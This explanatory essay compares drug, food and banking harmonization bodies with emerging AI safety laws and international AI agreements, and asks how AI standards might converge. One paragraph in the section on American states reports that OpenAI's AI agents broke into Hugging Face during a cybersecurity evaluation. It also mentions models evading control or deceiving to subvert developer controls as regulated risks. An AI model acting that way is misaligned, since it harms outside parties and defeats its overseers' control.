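# What past regulatory harmonization efforts predict about converging AI safety standards

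## What regulatory harmonization is, and how the drug, food and banking bodies work

Regulatory harmonization means making different countries' rules the same, or close enough that one way of complying satisfies all of them. Governments have pursued it for decades in medicines, food and banking, mostly through three bodies. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes testing guidelines for new drugs, the Codex Alimentarius Commission writes food standards, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets rules on how much capital banks must hold. Governments and AI companies now propose common safety standards for advanced AI. The records of these earlier efforts are some of the best evidence available on how that might go, because in each field countries with separate laws and rival industries tried to write one rulebook with no world government to impose it.

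### One drug, three sets of tests

In 1990, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States, Europe and Japan had to dose rodents with it and look for damage before giving it to a human volunteer. American and European regulators thought two weeks of dosing was enough. Japan's regulators wanted four, because they doubted that two weeks would reveal harm to the male reproductive organs. So a company whose animal data satisfied American and European regulators had to run a longer study before it could start a trial in Japan.

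Similar gaps existed throughout the drug application, from the chemical stability of the pill to the conduct of clinical trials. BioWorld reported that companies often had to perform one set of studies for Europe and another for Japan or the US. The United States had been even less open to foreign data. Until a rule change in 1985, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, would not approve a drug on foreign clinical data alone, according to Lee's 2005 law review comment, *What Is Past Is Prologue*. Companies also had to write up their results three times, once each for Europe, Japan and the US. In PharmaVoice's *Global harmony comes to drug development* (2001), an official of the American industry association described the solution as one common dossier to replace the three.

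Toxicologists from Japan's health ministry and the Japanese industry association settled the argument about rodents with an experiment comparing two weeks of dosing with four. They tested 24 substances, covering most classes of chemical that damage the testes. Weighing the organs and examining the tissue revealed the damage from most of the chemicals, and with a detailed sperm analysis added, the two-week study detected damage as well as the four-week one. ICH amended the two relevant guidelines in November 2000, and Japan reduced its requirement to two weeks.

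That case was unusually easy to harmonize because the countries disagreed about a fact that research could settle. Many other regulatory differences come from different appetites for risk, or from a government's wish to protect an industry, and research can't settle those. The word "harmonization" can also make a change sound better than it was. Regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan already had the same standards for testing whether drugs cause cancer by the late 1970s, according to *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, an article on drug carcinogenicity testing. ICH therefore had no differences to remove when, in the 1990s, it cut the long-term rodent tests from two species to one, plus a shorter alternative study. The article calls this a reduction of standards, which seems right whether or not the second species was worth keeping.

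### Five terms

In 1997, FDA described one goal of harmonization as identifying and then reducing differences in technical requirements among regulators. On this view, harmonization can be partial, and a company benefits when two rulebooks become more alike even if some differences remain.

Convergence is broader than harmonization. It means rules becoming more alike for any reason, including copying and market pressure, with or without an agreement. For example, a small country converges with a large neighbour without harmonizing if it copies the neighbour's chemicals law because its own exporters already comply with it.

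Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests, inspections or approvals. Testing, inspection and certification of this sort are known as conformity assessment. Lee uses "mutual recognition" more narrowly, for a country that approves a drug mainly because another country has approved it, with no full assessment of its own. In both senses, a regulator accepts another's assessment even though their rules may differ, whereas harmonized regulators apply the same rules but each do their own assessment.

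A reference standard is a published common standard that national laws can cite and that courts or trade panels can use to judge national rules. A country can use one without having helped write it. A club is a limited group of countries that sets rules for itself and gives its members benefits it denies to outsiders.

Real bodies mix these, and ICH mixes nearly all of them. Its daily work is harmonization, but its membership rules are more like a club's. Before joining, a national regulator must have implemented at least three core guidelines, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials, as SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria joined. Full adherence is also rewarded. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* explains that the countries that fully adhere to ICH standards are generally the ones that count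 as "stringent regulatory authorities". Their agencies are the first to register almost all the novel drugs, and most of the vaccines, that developing countries use. ICH's dossier format has also become a reference standard in trade law. The trade pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the latter's successor all require the parties to review drug applications in a format consistent with it, according to *Analyzing the impact of trade and investment agreements on pharmaceutical policy*.

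So whether AI rules will converge through a club, a reference standard or mutual recognition is partly a question of which will dominate the mixture. Harmonization of Europe's drug rules, which Lee treats as the most advanced case, began in the mid-1970s and arrived at a mixture in 1995, when the European Union settled on two parallel procedures. Under one, a central committee assesses a drug for the whole bloc, and under the other, member states work from each other's approvals.

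### Why countries bother

The most obvious motive for harmonization is to avoid duplicated costs. The estimates Lee surveyed for the cost of bringing one new drug to market ranged from about $110 million, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, to more than $800 million, in an academic study that the industry favoured. Even at the low figure, repeating a study is expensive. Delay also costs money, because a company usually holds its patent before the regulator starts work, so each day of review uses up a day of the patent. A company that applies in several markets loses patent time in each one.

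Lee goes further and argues that the industry's wish to cut costs underlies virtually every reason given for harmonizing drug rules, including the ones that sound like public health: faster access for patients, better cooperation between agencies, and fewer people in redundant trials. This is a convincing account of who pushed hardest, but a weaker reason to dismiss the benefits. Volunteers are better off if they are spared a redundant trial, whoever lobbied for the change. Animals also benefited when ICH shortened the long rodent study from twelve months to six, which spared more than 80 rodents for each drug that patients would take for longer than a month.

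Trade is the main motive for harmonizing food standards. A limit on pesticide residue can keep out foreign grain as effectively as a tariff, and exporters often cannot tell whether the importing government set it to protect its citizens' health or its farmers' incomes. An agreed limit at least gives both sides a shared reference point in a dispute.

Another motive for harmonization is harm that crosses borders. A bank that fails in one country can cause losses at banks in another, whose supervisors had no say in how the failed bank was run. Governments also fear being undercut. If one government makes its banks safer by requiring them to hold more capital, those banks become less profitable than their foreign rivals, and the government comes under pressure to relent. Both worries apply readily to AI. A company can serve a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at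 a given time) to users almost anywhere, whatever the local rules, and a government that slows its own developers may fear that it is only giving foreign developers the lead. AI developers also face duplicated testing, as drug companies do. All the usual motives for harmonization are therefore present in AI, but they lead companies and governments to want different things. A company that wants to save money on testing will be happy with any single rule, while a government that fears a disaster abroad cares a great deal which rule is chosen.

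### ICH: regulators and companies at one table

ICH was founded in April 1990 by three regulators (the European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry) and the three associations of research-based drug companies in the same places. *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation*, a 2026 review, still lists all six on ICH's management committee. Industries rarely help found the bodies that write their rules, and much of the argument over ICH goes back to this choice. The defence is that the companies had run the studies, so they knew which tests caught problems and which only cost money.

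ICH has since grown far beyond its founders. It had 25 members and 41 observers in November 2025, after it admitted the Nigerian and South African regulators. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, after Pakistan and New Zealand joined as observers. Members include industry associations as well as regulators. The founders keep certain privileges. Each founding regulator must take part in every working group and can appoint two experts to each, while most other parties can appoint one and may choose not to take part.

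FDA's internal manual, *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), describes how a guideline is developed. Each one starts as a proposal in an annual round. The management committee ranks the proposals, and the Assembly of all members approves a few each spring. A small group then writes a concept paper describing the problem and how long the work should take. After that, the guideline goes through five numbered steps.

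In Step 1, an expert working group drafts the text and debates it until they reach consensus, and each party's lead expert signs it. In Step 2a, all the members, including companies, agree on the technical document, and in Step 2b the regulators alone endorse it as a draft guideline. In Step 3, each regulator publishes the draft at home for comment (the FDA does so in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal), and the working group revises the text in response. In Step 4, the regulators adopt the final version, and in Step 5 each puts it into practice under its own procedures.

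Industry must agree to the technical text in Step 2a, before the public sees it, but only regulators can turn that text into a guideline in Step 2b. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*, the Assembly works by consensus and votes when consensus fails. Only the regulatory members may vote on guidelines, a rule ICH adopted through reforms in the 2010s. Industry associations therefore have no vote on the final text, though they can do a lot to shape the draft that regulators vote on.

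The Q1 guideline, which covers how companies show that a drug keeps its strength and purity on the shelf, has just been through the later steps. ICH issued the draft in April 2025 and the final version, with several changes, on 26 November 2026, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Regulators can now start on Step 5.

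The distinction between those last two steps, adoption and implementation, will matter for AI. Adoption means agreeing on the text, and implementation means putting it into national law and practice. An ICH guideline has no legal force of its own. The regulatory members commit in ICH's articles of association to use the guidelines, but ICH cannot make them do so. Implementation varies by country. In the United States, the FDA reissues each text as one of its own guidance documents, which tell companies what the agency thinks but do not legally bind them. The FDA has less freedom to change these documents than those it writes alone. It has already approved the text inside ICH by the time its normal clearance process begins, so its reviewers may make only minor editorial changes. Anything bigger has to go back to all the ICH parties for approval.

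Companies follow the guidelines anyway, because regulators have promised to find any file that meets them acceptable in form. By mid-2021 ICH had produced 67 guidelines: 24 on manufacturing quality, 21 on clinical trials and the reporting of side effects, 15 on laboratory and animal safety tests, and seven that cut across these. It also runs a shared medical dictionary, so that the same side effect is recorded under the same name in Japan and the United States. More than 700 experts work on the texts at a time.

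The most visible product is the common dossier that the official in PharmaVoice was looking forward to, which ICH finalised in the early 2000s as the Common Technical Document. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*, a study of a joint scheme for registering medicines in southern Africa, describes its five modules. Module 1 holds regional material such as application forms and labels, and was never expected to be uniform. Modules 2 to 5 are the same everywhere and cover, in order, summaries, quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical trials. A company can therefore prepare those four modules once and change only Module 1 for each region.

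ICH has harmonized the evidence that drug regulators review, but not their decisions. As Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former Japanese regulator, notes in ICH's anniversary volume, a single data set can now win approval from several authorities. But each authority reviews the data itself and can still refuse. Governments that will never let a foreign agency decide which AI models their citizens may use could perhaps accept a similar arrangement, in which developers run one agreed set of safety tests and each government draws its own conclusions from the results.

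### Codex: nearly every country, and a separate court of scientists

Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963. "Codex Alimentarius" is Latin for "food code". Food trade and the use of additives and pesticides had been growing, while each country kept its own limits, definitions and labels. The Commission was given two jobs, to protect consumers' health and to ensure fair practice in the food trade. These goals often align, but the Commission has no formula for choosing between them when they conflict.

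ICH began with the three places that made most of the world's new drugs and later expanded. Codex, by contrast, is open to every member of its parent agencies. More than 180 countries and the European Union belong, and together they have almost all of the world's population. Companies and consumer groups can attend through international associations with observer status, but only governments decide. The Commission tries for consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a simple majority of the votes cast, with one vote per country.

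The Commission's procedure has eight steps. At Step 1 the Commission decides to start work on a standard. At Step 2 the secretariat arranges for someone to write a proposed draft, and at Step 3 governments and interested organisations comment on it. At Step 4 a specialised committee, which one member country hosts, chairs and largely pays for, considers the comments and revises the draft. At Step 5 the Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, makes it a draft standard. Steps 6 and 7 repeat the round of comments and the committee's revision, though the Commission can skip them when a text has wide support. At Step 8 the Commission adopts the text.

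Codex leaves the science to separate expert panels, which is the most interesting part of its design for AI. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which has met since 1956, before Codex existed, covers additives, contaminants and traces of veterinary drugs. A sister panel covers pesticides and another covers microbes. FAO and WHO choose the scientists, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments.

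Suppose, for example, that the highest daily dose of a sweetener that does rats no harm over their lifetimes is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. JECFA would usually divide that by 100, using a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats and another factor of ten in case some people are more sensitive than others. That gives an acceptable daily intake of 1 milligram per kilogram, or 60 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. JECFA's part ends there, and the governments in the Codex committee on food additives decide how much sweetener to allow in soft drinks, jam and chewing gum, so that a person with an ordinary diet stays under the acceptable daily intake.

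Scientists assess what is dangerous, and governments decide what to permit. The separation is never perfect, since choosing a hundredfold safety margin is itself a judgment about how careful to be. But a delegation that objects to a limit has to challenge either the evidence or the policy, and other delegations can see which. AI has no equivalent of the rat study that everyone trusts, so a JECFA for AI would have to start by agreeing on what to measure.

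Codex produces a large body of reference standards, made up of definitions of particular foods, codes of hygienic practice, labelling rules and thousands of numerical limits on residues and additives. Countries are free to ignore all of them, but a World Trade Organization treaty has given them considerable indirect weight since 1995, because a government that sets a stricter limit may have to justify it. A standard is a floor if countries may exceed it as they please, and a ceiling if they need special justification to exceed it. FAO and WHO did not set up Codex to write ceilings, but trade law has pushed its standards some way in that direction.

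### The Basel Committee: no legal power, and rules in more than a hundred countries

On 26 June 1974, the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on bets on the dollar. The banking day had ended in Germany, but it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and did not receive the dollars it owed them in return. A modest German bank had passed its losses to banks in other countries in one afternoon, and no supervisor was responsible for the whole transaction.

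The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich industrial countries, responded at the end of that year by creating what is now called the Basel Committee. It meets in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. Its members today are 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. The banks they supervise are not members, but they lobby the Committee and comment at length on its drafts.

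The Basel Committee works by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force because no treaty backs them. Members commit to writing the standards into their own law and applying them to their internationally active banks. The standards are minimums, so any country may require more. Formally, this is a weaker arrangement than ICH, whose members are bound by the articles of an association. Even so, Basel is the clearest case among the three bodies of outsiders adopting a group's rules. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted Basel rules in some form, and most of them had no part in writing them.

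The Basel Committee's first accord, Basel I, set one minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted loans in 1988, after pressure from the United States and Britain. Basel II, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk and added a charge for operational failures such as fraud. Basel III, from 2010, responded to the global financial crisis by requiring more and better capital, capping total borrowing and setting rules on ready cash.

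The arithmetic of Basel I is simple and worth doing once. Capital here means, roughly, the shareholders' own money, which takes the first loss when loans go bad. The rule is

capital ≥ 8% × (amount of the asset × its risk weight).

A loan of 100 to an ordinary company has a risk weight of 100%, so it counts in full, and the bank needs 8 of capital against it. It can borrow the other 92 from depositors and other lenders. If the company repays 95, the bank's shareholders lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the company repays 90, the loss of 10 uses up all 8 of the capital, and the remaining 2 falls on the depositors or whoever insures them.

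Other assets counted for less, on the theory that they were safer. In the table below, "OECD" means a group of mostly rich countries.

| A bank holds 100 of each | Risk weight under Basel I | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of an OECD government | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to an OECD bank | 20% | 1.6 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 4 |
| Loans to companies | 100% | 8 |
| Total: 400 | | 13.6 |

This bank meets the 8% standard with capital worth only 3.4% of what it owns. The gap comes from the risk weights, which were crude. Loans to companies counted at 100% whether the borrower was sound or nearly bankrupt. Basel II tried to fix that with models, and Basel III partly retreated from that approach with a cap on borrowing that ignores the weights.

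Governments wanted a common rule because a bank with a lower capital requirement can undercut its rivals. Suppose a bank makes a profit of 1 a year on a loan of 100. If its supervisor requires 8 of capital, the shareholders earn 12.5% on their money. If a foreign rival's supervisor requires 4, the rival's shareholders earn 25% on an identical loan, so the rival can cut its interest rate and take the customer. In the 1980s American and British officials thought Japanese banks had roughly that advantage. A country that acts alone on safety loses business, which is why AI policy people keep coming back to Basel.

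### Four tests

Whether these bodies are a good model for AI standards depends mostly on four aspects of their performance. One is speed, meaning how long countries take to agree on a proposed text and then write it into national law. Drug regulators can wait a few years for a common dossier format, but AI models change within months, so a slow standard may describe systems no one still uses.

Another is capture, in which regulators or standard-setters come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. ICH is the obvious candidate because companies were among its founders, but a body that excludes companies from its meetings can still depend on them for data, staff and technical understanding. AI regulators already depend on developers in this way.

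People disagree most about how harmonization affects strictness. Critics expect a lowest common denominator, a common rule no stricter than the least strict participant would accept. Harmonizers sometimes acknowledge that they want less than the strictest standard. One person whom BioWorld interviewed about the talks on a common drug dossier said that harmonizing up to the highest possible standard was "the last thing that anyone wants". That might be sensible if the highest standard required a redundant rat study, but it might also remove protections, so each rule has to be judged separately.

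A government can agree to a standard, pass the law and then not enforce it, which scholars call mock compliance. ICH, Codex and the Basel Committee cannot fine a government that does this. For Codex, the nearest thing to a sanction comes from the World Trade Organization. For Basel, it is mostly the higher price that other banks and investors charge a bank whose supervisor they do not trust.

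## Where national AI rules differ and what countries have agreed so far

AI regulators in different countries don't yet do the same job. American, European and Japanese drug regulators already did in 1990, when each reviewed new drugs before companies could sell them, though they disagreed about the evidence. China requires companies to clear a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public. The European Union lets companies release a model without permission but can fine them heavily afterwards. Three American states mostly require developers to publish and report information. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and Britain has no general AI law.

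### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates certain uses of AI and, separately, the largest models. The "high-risk" uses include screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and running medical devices. Companies that build such systems will have to document them, make human oversight possible and put them through conformity assessment, which they can often carry out themselves. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for some uses and August 2027 for others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. An amendment in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

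The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

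A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing and following it is an accepted way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. They normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

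### Three American states

California acted first in the United States with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a million billion useful operations a second, reaches 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in just under four months. A model trained on that cluster for one month would face the EU's strictest rules for models but would not be covered by SB 53.

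Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, use outside assessors and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes the results of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty is unusual because most product regulation starts at the point of sale.

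California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. But the law does not appoint a tester, and it does not give the state power to stop a release.

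New York's original bill was tougher. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had a different threshold, covering models that passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The amendments of March 2026 adopted California's definitions and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

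New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, compared with $1 million for any violation in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the two states' rules could diverge again.

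Illinois then copied both California and New York. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Where the two states differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the tougher version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). They took whistleblower protection from California and the higher repeat fines from New York. They also added a duty that neither state has: from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The weak point is that the developer may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper found no provision explicitly giving the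 state a right to see the full version.

New York loosened its requirements to bring them closer to California's, and Illinois set stricter ones than either. The three states converged without a binding agreement, and less than a year passed between the first law and the third. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concluded that they had in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), advised that a developer already set up to comply with the California and New York laws would need only modest adjustments until the audits begin.

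OpenAI has encouraged this process, which it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts the result. In July, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the company's case in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). Lehane listed published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core and warned states against adding much more or doing highly technical reviews themselves, as one would expect from a company that wants one rulebook. By September, though, OpenAI was asking for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane endorsed four more California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two of them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according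 to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. California will therefore have a system for approving auditors but won't require companies to hire one, while Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor but has no system for approving them.

California and Illinois also let federal rules substitute for their own. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one. Illinois has a similar clause but requires any federal substitute to include audits as rigorous as its own. Neither clause covers foreign law, so a developer that reports an incident to EU regulators must still report it to California.

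A developer may also have to report an incident under one set of rules but not the other. Suppose that thieves copy a model's weights and no one is hurt. The EU's code of practice gives the developer five days to report a serious security breach like this, but SB 53 treats theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. It is less clear whether SB 53 would require a report in a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August report by the evaluator METR. The attack injured nobody. SB 53 would require a report only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's own controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lehane's September proposals included a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model gets around.

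### The missing federal law

The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the main federal tester and works with developers by agreement.

Several bills would change this and override some or all of the state laws. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would suspend state laws for three years. The draft would also have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. In September Senate negotiators were working on a stronger text. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate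 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. No American government can now block a release under these frontier laws. If the Senate draft passed, the United States would go from one of the more permissive large jurisdictions to one of the stricter ones.

### China

China's rules depend on how a model is used, regardless of its size. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that never reaches the public. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch.

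The national standard for these assessments sets a numerical pass mark, which neither the American state laws nor the EU's code does. A developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining "socialist core values" to discrimination and breach of privacy. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. However, the test mostly measures what a chatbot says, so a model could pass easily while being very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

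Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A separate, voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers the risks that worry Western legislators most, such as loss of control and help with weapons. Its second version came out the same month. Chinese officials and Californian legislators therefore share some concerns, but China's binding rules address other risks.

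### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU, it regulates "high-impact" uses and very large models separately, but it sets the threshold for large models at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the same as California's. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

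Under its 2025 AI law, Japan asks companies to cooperate with the government. Ministers can investigate serious cases and give advice, but they can't fine anyone. Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators in areas such as medicine, finance and communications, an approach that the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* called "proportionate" and "flexible". But Britain has built one of the strongest public testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models by agreement with their developers.

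| Jurisdiction | Covers | Trigger | Main duties | Who tests | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (large models) | Developers with models on the EU market | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Developer, normally with outside evaluators under the code; the Commission may also test | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
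| California | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations | Publish framework and reports; report incidents in 15 days | Developer | $1 million |
| New York (from 2027) | As California | 10²⁶ operations | As California, but incidents in 72 hours | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from 2027, audits from 2028) | As California | 10²⁶ operations | As New York, plus a yearly audit | Developer; auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
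| US federal government | Developers who volunteer | New frontier model | None | Federal agencies, by agreement | None |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | Public use, above all if it can shape opinion | Security assessment, filing, labels | Developer or contractor, then the regulator | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Developers and operators serving Korean users | 10²⁶ operations, or high-impact use | Manage and report risks; label AI output | Developer | 30 million won |
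| Japan | All AI businesses | None | Cooperate with the government | Developer | None |
| Britain | No general AI law | None | Existing sector rules | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None specific to AI |

The penalties differ more than the duties. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European penalty is $300 million. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in any of the three states and about $20,000 in South Korea. A company that can't meet every deadline therefore has a strong financial reason to meet the European one first.

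Rules often use computing power as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, since better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation. California's legislators foresaw this problem, so from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, taking account of international standards. These yearly reviews could bring an international threshold, if one ever exists, into Californian law.

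### The Paris Declaration

The most detailed international text on frontier AI dates from 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

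The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises to nine governments, none of which is their own. Google's absence is weak evidence of how it will behave in Europe, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which is much more demanding and is backed by law.

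The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. These evaluation commitments are the most promising part of the Paris text. They resemble the common dossier that ICH created for medicines, but ICH had a staff, working groups and regulators who controlled most of the market for new drugs. The Paris text sets no deadline and makes no organisation responsible, though it mentions that the existing network of government AI institutes could help.

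All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, backed by independent evaluation. The developers' own promise on third-party assessment is weaker. They will support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which a developer that already gives outsiders some access can read as permission to continue as before. The promise to build ways of shutting models down is firmer because it covers training and internal use as well as public release. However, it applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes open models once people have downloaded them.

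The declaration's language is most tentative on incident reporting. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing warnings quickly. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover, but they don't promise to do so. Governments do make one plain commitment, to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration has no legal force and sets no penalties. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth, which is hard to dispute as a description of the text.

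### A treaty, a dialogue and a British plan

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and larger than it, has produced the only binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan have signed it. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. Parties must make sure that public bodies using AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty exempts national security. It contains no computing threshold, list of dangerous capabilities or testing requirement, so a country could ratify it without changing anything for a frontier developer.

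The United Nations has the widest membership and has agreed the least. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), puts attendance at 170 countries. A new scientific panel presented its first assessment there. Its 40 members serve as individuals, like the scientists who advise Codex, but the panel has no government committees, as Codex does, to turn its findings into limits. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that AI scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, and they ask for a formal channel between the two before the dialogue resumes in May 2027. They also want a common baseline built from existing documents, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which AI companies promised to publish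 safety frameworks.

Britain hopes to get further through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. On the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) that London wanted to take international AI standards to that G20. Three weeks later, the UK Prime Minister's Office described Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before any British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 is attractive because the United States and China both belong to it (they also hold their own talks), but it works by consensus, so either country can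 weaken the text.

### Words, procedures and thresholds

Governments now use many of the same terms for AI. SB 53, the EU's code, the Paris Declaration and China's voluntary framework all list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as the central dangers. The same term can still mean different things in different places. For example, the European and Californian definitions of a large model differ by a factor of ten. Even so, this level of agreement would have been much harder to find in 2023.

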